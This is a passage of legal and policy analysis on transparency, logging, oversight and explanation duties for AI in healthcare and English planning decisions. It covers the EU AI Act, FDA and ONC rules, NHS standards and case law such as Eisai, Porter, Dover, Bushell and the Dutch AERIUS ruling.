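The Michigan researchers could test the Epic sepsis model because their hospital had kept the model's scores. The plaintiffs in Minnesota needed a court order to get documents on how nH Predict works. Regulators can require makers and hospitals to produce some of this evidence without a lawsuit. Their rules differ in what evidence they require, who can see it and when.

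### What European makers must show hospitals

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, including a typical sepsis alert. The Act also lists high-risk stand-alone uses, and the main ones in health are emergency triage, decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance.

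The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software counts only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, not if it only saves time or assists the user. A program that limits a CT scanner's radiation dose would qualify, but one that only speeds up the paperwork would not. The maker determines the intended purpose, so the classification depends partly on how the maker describes its product.

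Makers of stand-alone systems can also decide that a product on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register such products in a public database. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and kept a simplified registration, so outsiders can at least see which makers have exempted themselves.

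Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required inputs, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain an output, which suggests that some lawful systems will have none. A hospital could probably interpret a sepsis score of 55% correctly if the maker explained in the instructions what the score predicts, over what period, and how often patients with that score develop sepsis.

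Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes, and let the maker and the hospital monitor how the system works. The Act lists the minimum contents of the log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, including the times of use and the people who checked the result, but it has no such list for medical software. A maker might argue that a log of scores and system errors is enough. The family in the earlier example would also need to know that the lactate result was pending and what the nurse saw. Technical standards could specify what the logs must contain, but they have been delayed.

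### What hospitals must keep, and what patients can ask for

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The trials described earlier suggest that awareness is not enough, because even physicians trained in AI accepted planted errors.

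Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It doesn't specify how much time they should have for each case. A hospital that allowed one minute for a three-minute check might argue that it had complied, though "support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work.

The July amendment also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Hospitals and makers previously had to ensure that staff who used any AI system had sufficient *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge to use it sensibly. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers under a separate requirement.

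Hospitals must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be far too short for breast screening. If a programme invites women every two years, a cancer that the software missed might not appear for more than a year, and by then the hospital might have deleted the score. The maker must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still learn how the model was supposed to work even if the score for a particular woman's scan was gone.

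The Act gives patients much less than hospitals. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital or authority must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 26, it must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. But both duties apply only to the stand-alone uses on the Act's list.

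A patient whom triage software placed too low in an emergency queue could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86. A patient whose cancer was missed because of an AI-enabled imaging device generally could not, unless the device also fell within a listed use. Data-protection law gives separate rights to information about some automated decisions. It is hard to see why the second patient should have the weaker claim. Device law focuses on whether a product is safe for patients in general, and the AI Act largely keeps that approach.

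Even where the right applies, a hospital can meet it without analysing the model's internal workings. It could say that the software rated the patient as less urgent based on her pulse and breathing, and that the nurse saw this rating and agreed with it after examining her. A false account of the model's reasoning would not be a "meaningful" explanation, but the Act sets no test for whether an account is faithful or merely plausible.

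### When the European duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

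The stated reasons for the amendment are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that enforce the Act and assess products. Without standards, makers would have to guess how much logging is enough. Patients get no new protection during the delay, although existing device law already requires makers to produce clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale.

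Cooley explains that if a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an X-ray tool in 2030 that never had to meet the AI Act's logging requirements. The exemption also gives makers a reason to delay major improvements. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may help patients in some public hospitals.

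Device makers complain that they will have to prove similar things under two laws. The amendment addressed this for machinery by moving most of the AI requirements into machinery law. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit particular duties where device law already protects people equally well. To do so, it must identify the overlap, name the products and duties concerned, and set conditions that maintain the level of protection.

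This could reasonably spare a maker from writing two risk-management files for one sepsis alert. Using it to avoid the logging duty should be harder, because EU device law has no equally specific requirement for automatic logs.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise device law would go further. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, much as the amendment provides for machinery. The Commission would decide how much of Articles 12 to 14 to write back into device law, and that would determine what hospitals could demand. Until lawmakers settle this, manufacturers are preparing for a 2028 deadline, but the rules that apply by then may be different.

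### When American software escapes device review

In the United States, software may be exempt from medical device regulation if doctors can check its advice for themselves. Congress created this exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency applies it.

Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

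- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

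A program that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, however clear its explanations are. Software for patients and their carers does not qualify for the exception either, because its users are not health professionals. Whether a program that suggests drugs from a patient's record qualifies often depends on the fourth condition.

The FDA recommends that the maker describe the software's inputs, general logic, underlying data and clinical test results in plain language, but it does not insist that the doctor be able to follow every calculation. It also recommends that the software show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and warn of missing or unexpected values. The hypothetical sepsis software would fall short of the last recommendation because it filled in a normal lactate result without a warning.

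The FDA also considers that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, so software that issues alerts for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis generally remains a medical device. This is realistic because it accounts for the conditions in which people use the software as well as what appears on the screen.

The FDA's January guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the agency expected software outside device regulation to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A doctor might accept a single answer too readily, but lists did not prevent this among the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. A more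 serious problem is that the software's maker has to decide in advance when only one option is appropriate, and the patient may have a reason to prefer another.

The exception rewards makers for showing the basis of their software's advice, which Rudin's supporters should welcome. It also fits London's view, because the regulator tests opaque software that fails the fourth condition. But the exception depends only on whether a doctor *can* review the advice. Nobody has to show that doctors given this information actually reject bad recommendations, and the trials give little reason to assume they do.

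### The 31 facts about predictive tools

Software that is not reviewed as a medical device may still reach millions of patients through their electronic records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software, according to the office (ASTP/ONC, 2025).

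ONC used this influence to make developers disclose more about their models. HHS (2023), the health department, announced a rule called HTI-1 and described its transparency requirements as the first of their kind. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied as part of certified software. These covered who built and funded the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its risks and limits, the data behind it, its test results, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

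The list could have helped with some of the faults described earlier. If a hospital had read that a risk score predicted the cost of care, it would have had reason to ask whether cost was a good guide to need. A hospital would have learned less about the Epic model, because the developer would presumably have reported its own flattering test results, but the hospital could have compared those results with its own.

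Another ONC rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes the 31 facts and the risk-management duty. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that begin on 1 January 2027. The requirement will have lasted just under two years.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that, at the proposal stage, the office also cited a lack of proven clinical benefit and the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation. The final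 rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that easier certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

The estimated savings from the HTI-5 rule cover all of its changes, so they don't show how much the AI requirements cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $108.1 million a year, which are worth about $1.55 billion today if they continue forever and are discounted at 7% a year. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, including the one on decision support.

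Most commenters opposed the proposal to drop the 31 facts. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams, rather than doctors at the bedside. A committee could read the facts before buying a tool and later check the tool against them. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them.

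The critics have the better argument about who the readers are. A description of the training data is useful to the person choosing the software, but not to a sepsis nurse with a dozen alerts to answer. If few clinicians opened the display, ONC could have dropped it and required one public document for each tool. However, the critics have not shown that the 31 facts prevented any harm, and a developer could meet the requirement with vague answers.

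The discrimination rule still requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age. But developers will no longer have to supply that information under their certification. Large hospitals can use their contracts to require developers to supply the 31 facts. A small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to do this, and may also lack the staff to run its own tests.

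The office had originally proposed removing many more criteria, 34 in all, including those on audit reports and tamper-resistant logs of who had viewed or changed a patient's record. Pennic reports that the final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements, so the criteria for these logs appear to have survived. The logs can show that a nurse opened a record at 03:40, but they don't have to store the score the software gave at that moment.

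The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed several of the changes, without mentioning the AI requirements in its statement.

### Safety documents in the NHS

In England, the two NHS standards described earlier, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require makers and healthcare organisations to address possible harm. Each maker and organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with suitable experience. For the sepsis software, the hazard log should include the possibility that the model treats a pending result as normal.

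The standards apply to health software whether or not it uses AI or counts as a medical device, so they cover more software than device law does. But a safety case can cover screens and passwords thoroughly and still miss a model that performs badly for one group of patients.

Device rules in Great Britain date largely from 2002, and they let makers certify many low-risk software products themselves. The MHRA plans to put more AI products into higher classes, which would require independent assessment. In September 2025 it set up a national commission on AI in healthcare to recommend a new framework, with publication planned for 2026. Since June 2025, stronger rules have required device makers to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents.

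### Who may refuse to pay for care

Some American states regulate the people who review care more closely than the models they use. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, cannot rely solely on group data, and must be open to inspection by the state. A program like nH Predict could still estimate a patient's length of stay from earlier cases, but the insurer could not deny care on that basis alone.

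Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". This wording leaves open whether software has partly made a denial when it recommends one and a doctor agrees. It arguably has not if the doctor would have refused anyway, and it plainly has if the doctor would have approved without the recommendation, but the record would look the same in both cases.

Requiring a doctor's involvement does not guarantee a real review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a simple program that matched diagnoses with procedures, which Cigna said helped speed up payments. A state inspector could detect such quick denials from the time of each decision and the number of cases each doctor handled, without seeing any code.

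State laws also do not protect many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so California's rule would not have protected someone in Gene Lokken's position, though Medicare has its own requirements for individual assessment and professional review. States also have little power over coverage decisions by employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly.

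### Whether patients must know that AI took part

In Texas, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell the patient, even when the practitioner makes the diagnosis. California, by contrast, requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI only if no licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

The usual argument for disclosure comes from informed consent. Patients can choose between treatments only if they know what might affect the choice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Suppose a model tested on very few pregnant women is used to recommend a drug for a pregnant patient. She might well want to know about the limited testing before accepting the drug,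 and she could then ask for a second opinion.

One argument against requiring doctors to tell patients about AI is that they already rely on laboratory machines, risk calculators and colleagues without mentioning them all. The law professor Glenn Cohen argued in a 2020 article that American informed-consent law probably does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. If every form says that the hospital "may use AI", patients will learn to ignore the notice. A doctor might also see the notice as shifting responsibility to the patient.

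Requiring doctors to tell patients about software when it affects their care would be more useful than a general notice. The duty could apply if the software changed the diagnosis, if the doctor could not confirm its advice, or if it was poorly tested on similar patients. The citizens' juries described earlier mostly preferred an accurate system without explanations for diagnosing strokes, but nobody asked them to give up the right to know that a machine was involved. Hospitals can tell patients that a model was involved even if nobody can interpret how it works.

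### A working copy of the model

Companies and patients may also need to test a model that shapes health policy. In *R (Eisai Ltd) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), the English Court of Appeal considered a spreadsheet used in a decision on Alzheimer's drugs. The institute, known as NICE, advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. It had recommended the drugs only for patients with moderate disease, which excluded those at an earlier stage.

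NICE used the model to estimate the cost of each *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a measure that combines how long people live with how well they live:

cost per QALY = (extra cost of treatment − savings elsewhere) / QALYs gained

Suppose a drug costs £3,000 more per patient, saves £1,000 in other care and gains 0.05 QALYs. The net cost is £2,000 for 0.05 QALYs, or £40,000 per QALY, which is above the £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE generally accepted at the time. If the saving were £1,600, the result would fall to £28,000. In this invented example, a £600 change in one assumption could reverse the recommendation.

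NICE had given the drug company Eisai a read-only copy of the spreadsheet model, so Eisai could not change an assumption and see a new result. Eisai argued that it needed a working version to test how reliable the model was. NICE replied that it had already disclosed a great deal and that dealing with comments on a working version would take more time and money. The court ruled for Eisai because a fair consultation had to give the company enough information to respond properly on a central part of the decision.

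NICE recommended the drugs for mild disease too in 2011, but only after a new appraisal with newer evidence. This doesn't prove that the original model was wrong or that releasing it led to the new recommendation.

The case shows that a working copy of a model can be a useful alternative to an explanation. Eisai could use the copy to find out for itself which assumptions mattered, whereas a written account might have told it only which ones NICE considered important. Similarly, if a health authority used a neural network to decide which patients qualified for a new drug, challengers could change the patients' details and see who gained or lost eligibility. A supplier worried about its secrets could let challengers run these tests on its own servers, but it would have to allow enough tests for the results to be informative.

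*Eisai* concerned a formal consultation on national guidance, so it does not give every patient a right to run the software behind a diagnosis. Its reasoning applies most strongly when a public body consults on a decision that depends heavily on a model.

### Can an opaque model comply?

None of these rules includes Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models where an interpretable one performs equally well. An opaque model could meet most of the rules with enough supporting evidence.

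| Rule | Could an opaque model comply? | What the maker or user must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if users can interpret its output properly | Instructions, logs and competent overseers |
| FDA exception for decision support | Possibly, if doctors can review the basis of its advice | A clear account of the inputs, logic, data and tests |
| NHS safety standards | Yes | A hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer |
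| California's law on denials | Yes | A licensed reviewer who considers the individual patient |
| Fair consultation, as in *Eisai* | Possibly, if others can test it | A working version where fairness requires one |

The FDA's exception comes closest to requiring interpretability, but a maker can choose device review instead. Elsewhere, the law relies mainly on documents, logs and a person competent to disagree with the software. These protections suit software that suggests a drug from a published guideline, because the doctor can check the suggestion against the guideline.

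These requirements work much less well for a model that detects disease from patterns no doctor can see. If such a model predicted sepsis six hours before any symptoms appeared, a nurse who examined the patient would find nothing wrong and would have no independent reason to agree or disagree. Her competence and her authority to override the alert would not help her decide whether to do so. The hospital would need good evidence of how often the model is right about similar patients when the nurse can find nothing wrong.

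## What planning law and administrative law require

A planning officer can check most of a draft against the drawings, the policies and the street, whereas a nurse may have no way to check a sepsis warning that comes before any symptoms. English planning law relies on officers being able to make these checks. It has many rules about what officers must consider and when they must give reasons, but almost none about which tools they may use.

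An applicant whose council refuses permission can appeal to a planning inspector, and needs to know which objections to answer. Neighbours can challenge an approval only by asking the High Court for judicial review of whether it was lawful, normally within six weeks. Without the council's reasons, they can't tell whether there is anything to challenge. The wider public needs to see that the council applied its policies, because the next applicant will expect the same treatment.

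### When a council owes reasons

The duties to give reasons for planning decisions come from separate regulations and from case law, not from the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 itself. The UK Supreme Court set them out in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017).

| Decision | What the decision-maker must provide |
|---|---|
| Council refuses permission or adds conditions | Full reasons, stated "clearly and precisely" |
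| Officer grants permission | A written record of the reasons and of any alternatives the officer considered and rejected |
| Committee grants permission | Usually nothing further, though fairness sometimes requires reasons |
| Council approves a scheme that needs an environmental assessment | The main reasons and considerations |
| Inspector decides an appeal | Full reasons |

Between 2003 and 2013, councils also had to summarise their reasons for every approval. Ministers dropped this requirement partly because officers' reports usually explained a decision in far more detail than the summary. The law on approvals therefore depends heavily on the officer's report being a genuine account of the reasoning, and in 2013 nobody had reason to question whether a person had written it.

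These reports matter even more under the National Scheme of Delegation, which took effect in England on 31 October 2026, according to Designing Buildings. *Planning committee modernisation* (2026), a July opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind new regulations, described the government's proposal. Officers would decide all householder applications and all small housing and commercial schemes. They would also decide many larger applications, unless these met set criteria and both a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agreed to send them to committee, so the officer could block a referral.

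The government bases its case for the scheme partly on appeals. A third of appeals over large housing developments follow a committee's refusal against its officers' advice, and 79% of those appeals succeed. This suggests that officers predict inspectors' views well, although developers are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. These figures are not evidence about house extensions.

Committees should no longer see the householder applications that PlanAssist handles, but officers must record their reasons for every approval, which committees generally do not have to do. A neighbour whose case would once have gone to committee may now get a better explanation in writing, if the officer did the reasoning.

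### What counts as an adequate reason

The leading test comes from *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Mrs Porter, a Romany Gypsy, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on Green Belt land she owned, without planning permission. Policy allowed such a home only in "very special circumstances". An inspector decided that her status as a Gypsy, her serious illnesses and the lack of any other site for her amounted to such circumstances, and granted permission. The Court of Appeal wanted "a much fuller analysis" and quashed the permission, but the Lords restored it.

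Lord Brown summarised what the law expects of reasons:

- They must be intelligible and explain the conclusions on the main points in dispute.
- They can be brief and need not mention every consideration.
- They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker misunderstood a policy or made some other legal error.
- They should help a disappointed developer judge the chances of a different scheme, and help opponents see how the policy may apply in future.
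- A challenger must show that inadequate reasons caused them real disadvantage.

Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided Mrs Porter's case differently, but found "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

One sentence might be enough to explain the refusal of a house extension. If the reason given is "The wall would stand a metre from the neighbour's only kitchen window and block most of the view", the owner can work out what to change. "The proposal would harm residential amenity" is too vague, because the owner can't tell whether a lower wall or a shorter extension would succeed.

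*Dover* concerned a much larger scheme, which included 521 homes and a retirement village in protected countryside in Kent. The officers' report, about 135 pages long, recommended approving the scheme with only 365 homes, to spare the most exposed land. The developer's consultants said the smaller scheme would lose money, but the council's own advisers disagreed. The committee approved all 521 homes in one evening. According to the minutes, supporters believed screening could minimise the harm to the landscape. The officers had advised that screening would be largely ineffective, and nobody explained why the committee disagreed.

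The council admitted breaking the duty to state its main reasons, but argued that it could supply them later. The Supreme Court quashed the permission. It also held that fairness can require a council to give reasons even where no regulation does, typically when councillors approve a controversial scheme against their officers' advice and contrary to an important policy. When councillors follow the advice, a court will normally infer that they adopted the reasons in the officers' report.

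### When software drafts the officer's report

No English court appears to have ruled, in a reported judgment, on a planning decision that a language model helped to draft, but *Porter* and *Dover* suggest how a court might approach one.

A language model can easily produce text that looks adequate. Lord Brown quoted Lord Bridge's earlier warning against testing decision-makers' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning", which was meant to protect sound decisions with clumsy explanations. Software creates the opposite risk, a polished explanation for a decision that nobody thought through. Courts also read planning decisions generously, and Lord Brown noted that Mrs Porter's inspector was a highly experienced planner and surveyor. An officer's experience is a weaker reason for generosity if the officer only accepted a paragraph from a machine-written draft.

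Still, people often adopt reasons that someone else wrote, as councillors do with officers' reports. An officer who checks a draft and agrees with it adopts its reasons, but if the officer signs it unread, the report does not give the officer's reasons, because the officer had none. Signing unread also raises a problem of delegation, because the Local Government Act 1972 lets councils delegate decisions to committees, officers and other councils, but does not mention software.

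A neighbour would find it hard to prove that an officer had not read the draft. But councils have a duty of candour in judicial review, so they might have to disclose the tool's log, its original recommendation and the officer's edits.

A language model can also write convincing reasons after a decision has been made. In *Ermakov*, a housing case from the 1990s, the Court of Appeal held that a council could use later evidence to clarify its reasons but not normally to replace them. In *Dover*, the Supreme Court observed that the council had not tried to write out its reasons in the three years since granting permission. A council could now generate such reasons in a minute, but a judge would have good cause to distrust them. Dated versions of the report would show which reasons existed when the officer made the decision.

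The mistakes from the proposed planning trial would probably have these legal consequences if an officer adopted them in approving an extension:

| Mistake in the draft | Could a neighbour challenge the approval? |
|---|---|
| A policy's "must" becomes "should normally" | Yes, because misreading a policy is a legal error |
| The draft describes a drawing that the applicant has replaced | Yes, if the mistake affected the decision |
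| The draft omits a conservation area | Yes, because councils have a legal duty to pay special attention to these areas |
| The summary of a letter omits the main objection | Yes, if the officer never considered that objection |
| The draft says only that the extension "respects the character of the area" | Perhaps, if the area's character was a main point in dispute |

The neighbour doesn't have to explain the software's mistake. It is enough to prove that the officer overlooked the conservation area, even if no one can interpret the model that left it out. But even if the neighbour proves this, the court must normally refuse a remedy if the council would very probably have approved the extension anyway.

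An officer who overrules PlanAssist probably does not have to explain separately why the software was wrong. In *Dover*, the councillors had rejected the considered advice of their own professional staff on a scheme of wide public concern, which is very different from an officer rejecting a software recommendation about a rear extension.

Equality law also requires public bodies, including councils choosing a planning tool, to consider how their actions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether their face-recognition software was biased. The court did not accept the supplier's wish to keep the software's details secret as an excuse. A council that buys a planning tool should therefore ask for the results of bias tests, not just an assurance that the supplier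 ran some.

### Motorway forecasts in *Bushell*

Decisions on large projects often depend on technical forecasts, and courts have taken different views of how far the public may contest them.

In 1973 an inquiry opened into two stretches of motorway near Birmingham. The case for building them depended on how much traffic there would be in 1990. The government estimated this with a method from the Red Book, a published manual. The method generally assumed that traffic would grow at the same rate on rural roads across the country, and that growth would slow as vehicle ownership approached its limit. Forecasts for a single road could be wrong by 10% to 20%.

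The inspector let objectors criticise the method and call their own experts, but did not let them cross-examine the government's witnesses about it. In the House of Lords' *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), four of the five judges held that this was fair. Lord Diplock reasoned as follows:

1. A local inquiry is not a trial. It exists to inform the minister, and cross-examination is only one way of testing evidence.
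2. The government used the method to compare the need for new motorways across the whole country, so the method was part of national policy.
3. An inspector who hears only the evidence at one local inquiry is badly placed to judge a national method. Parliament or some other national forum should do it.
4. The objectors' criticisms were already in the inspector's report for the minister to read.

Lord Edmund-Davies disagreed. In his view, a forecast is a matter of expertise and does not become policy merely because a government department relies on it. The objectors had wanted to question the department's traffic engineer to expose the method's weaknesses, and Lord Edmund-Davies thought this questioning might have changed the inspector's conclusions.

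Later events support the dissent to some extent. In 1975, before the minister made a decision, the department replaced the method with one that predicted slower growth. The minister applied the new figures, found that they made no material difference, and approved the roads without reopening the inquiry. The majority accepted this too. Later that month, the government's position was that inquiries could discuss how national methods applied to a particular road, but not the methods themselves (Hansard, 1980).

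### Nitrogen permits in the Netherlands

The Dutch dispute concerned farms near protected nature reserves. Livestock manure releases ammonia, and the nitrogen in it can damage sensitive plants when it settles on a reserve. A farmer who wanted to expand had to calculate the effect with a government program called AERIUS. The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, describes the thresholds:

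| Nitrogen added to a reserve, in mol per hectare a year | What the farmer generally needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Nothing |
| Above 0.05 and up to 1 | To notify the authorities |
| Above 1 | A permit |

Suppose the program calculated 0.9 mol for a new cattle shed, so the farmer only had to notify the authorities. If emissions per cow were really 15% higher, the result would be 1.035 mol and the farmer would need a permit. Anyone who wanted to contest the shed would therefore need to know what emissions per cow the program assumed.

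AERIUS was free to use online and came with 190 fact sheets, but the court found important gaps. Benhadi (2019) lists ten of them in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*. The government had not published the calculations behind the 0.05 threshold. It also had not shown how it estimated the share of farms that would close, or how the program allowed for animals moving to farms near one group of reserves.

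The court reasoned that people can't check a partly automated decision if they can't see the choices, data and assumptions behind it. For them the program is a "black box", and they face the government in court on unequal terms. Ministers therefore had to publish this information in good time, without being asked. People could then examine it themselves or hire an expert, and a judge could review the permits properly. According to an assessment of the case quoted in Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, "the Minister herself could not explain the system."

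Benhadi traces the principle to earlier disputes about noise. In a 2015 case over a ring road in Groningen, the minister argued that objectors could have made an appointment to see the coordinates in the noise model. The court held that the minister should have published them, or at least announced where people could see them.

The nitrogen programme itself collapsed in 2019 for a different reason, after the same court ruled that it allowed new emissions based on uncertain future improvements.

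### What the two cases mean for AI

The English and Dutch rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Red Book was public, and Lord Diplock agreed that objectors needed enough information to challenge the facts and arguments behind the scheme. The Dutch court required disclosure but gave no one a right to cross-examine officials. The rulings differ mainly in where people can contest a national assumption. In the Netherlands they could do so in a case about one farm's permit, while *Bushell* left such arguments largely to ministers and Parliament.

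*Bushell* would be weak support for a council arguing that a homeowner cannot challenge PlanAssist at an appeal because it is a national tool. The Lords protected a common method for deciding which motorways to build first. Whether software mistook a bathroom window for a bedroom window is a question about one house, and an inspector can answer it by looking at the drawing. *Eisai*, the later case about the Alzheimer's drug model, also supports letting people test a model that a decision depends on.

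The Dutch rule would be harder to apply to a language model. The government could write down the assumptions in AERIUS about farm closures, but nobody can list the assumptions in billions of weights. A council could still publish the tool's instructions, policy index, model version and test results, and let objectors rerun their own case with one fact changed.

That last step matters because a list of inputs doesn't show which of them affected the result. Benhadi mentions a noise study in which someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow. The program had automatically ignored it, but an objector who saw the entry might have thought the result was wrong.

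### Rights over automated decisions

European data-protection law restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone company that refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

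The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring that an explanation be faithful. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not meet that requirement.

British courts can consider this ruling but don't have to follow it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has relaxed the older restrictions, so an organisation may now generally let a computer make significant decisions about people, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

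These safeguards apply only if no person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. An officer who visits the site, reads the objections and rewrites part of the draft is clearly involved in a meaningful way, so the safeguards do not apply. But an applicant could reasonably argue that the decision was automated if the officer approved 40 drafts in an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. Between these extremes, much depends on whether the officer had the time, information and authority to reach a different conclusion.

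In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU court went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, PlanAssist's recommendation might count as a decision even though an officer signs the report. British courts don't have to follow this ruling either.

The rights have other limits in planning. They belong to individuals, so a development company can't use them. A neighbour may not be able to use them either, because a decision about the house next door is mainly about someone else's application.

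The EU's AI Act would add little, because its list of high-risk uses covers emergency triage and eligibility for essential public benefits, but not planning permits. A Dutch or German council's drafting tool would therefore not normally be subject to the logging and oversight duties that apply to a sepsis alert. The list does include AI that helps judges apply the law to the facts, so software that helped a judge decide a planning dispute could count as high-risk. The Act does not bind English councils, because the UK has left the EU.

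### Who has to declare the use of AI

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what public bodies should publish about the algorithmic tools they use. Each entry has a short description for the general public, then details of the tool's owner, its role in decisions, its data, its risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Government policy makes it compulsory for central departments and some public agencies, but no statute extends it to councils. Entries describe tools rather than individual decisions, so a homeowner can't learn from one whether the council used the tool on their application.

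Some planning applicants face stricter rules on AI than the councils that decide their applications. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* requires applicants to declare any generative AI that created or materially altered part of an application. They must identify the affected document or image, explain how they used AI, and state whether anyone has checked the result and who is responsible for it. Spelling checks and routine formatting are exempt.

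Councils that want these four facts from applicants have no good reason to withhold them about their own use of software. The facts would fit in a short note at the end of an officer's report. A neighbour could then see that software had summarised her letter, and ask whether the officer had read the original.

The Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals, asked for similar declarations in guidance issued in September 2024. Pinnock and Polycarpou, two planning lawyers, quote its definition of AI, which is broad enough to cover spellcheckers and perhaps spreadsheet formulas. An inspector examining the H2 Teesside project asked everyone involved whether they had used AI, and all who replied said no. Pinnock and Polycarpou suspect that many had used ordinary editing software. If the true answer is almost always yes, a declaration provides very little information, so Mid Devon's exemption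 is an improvement.

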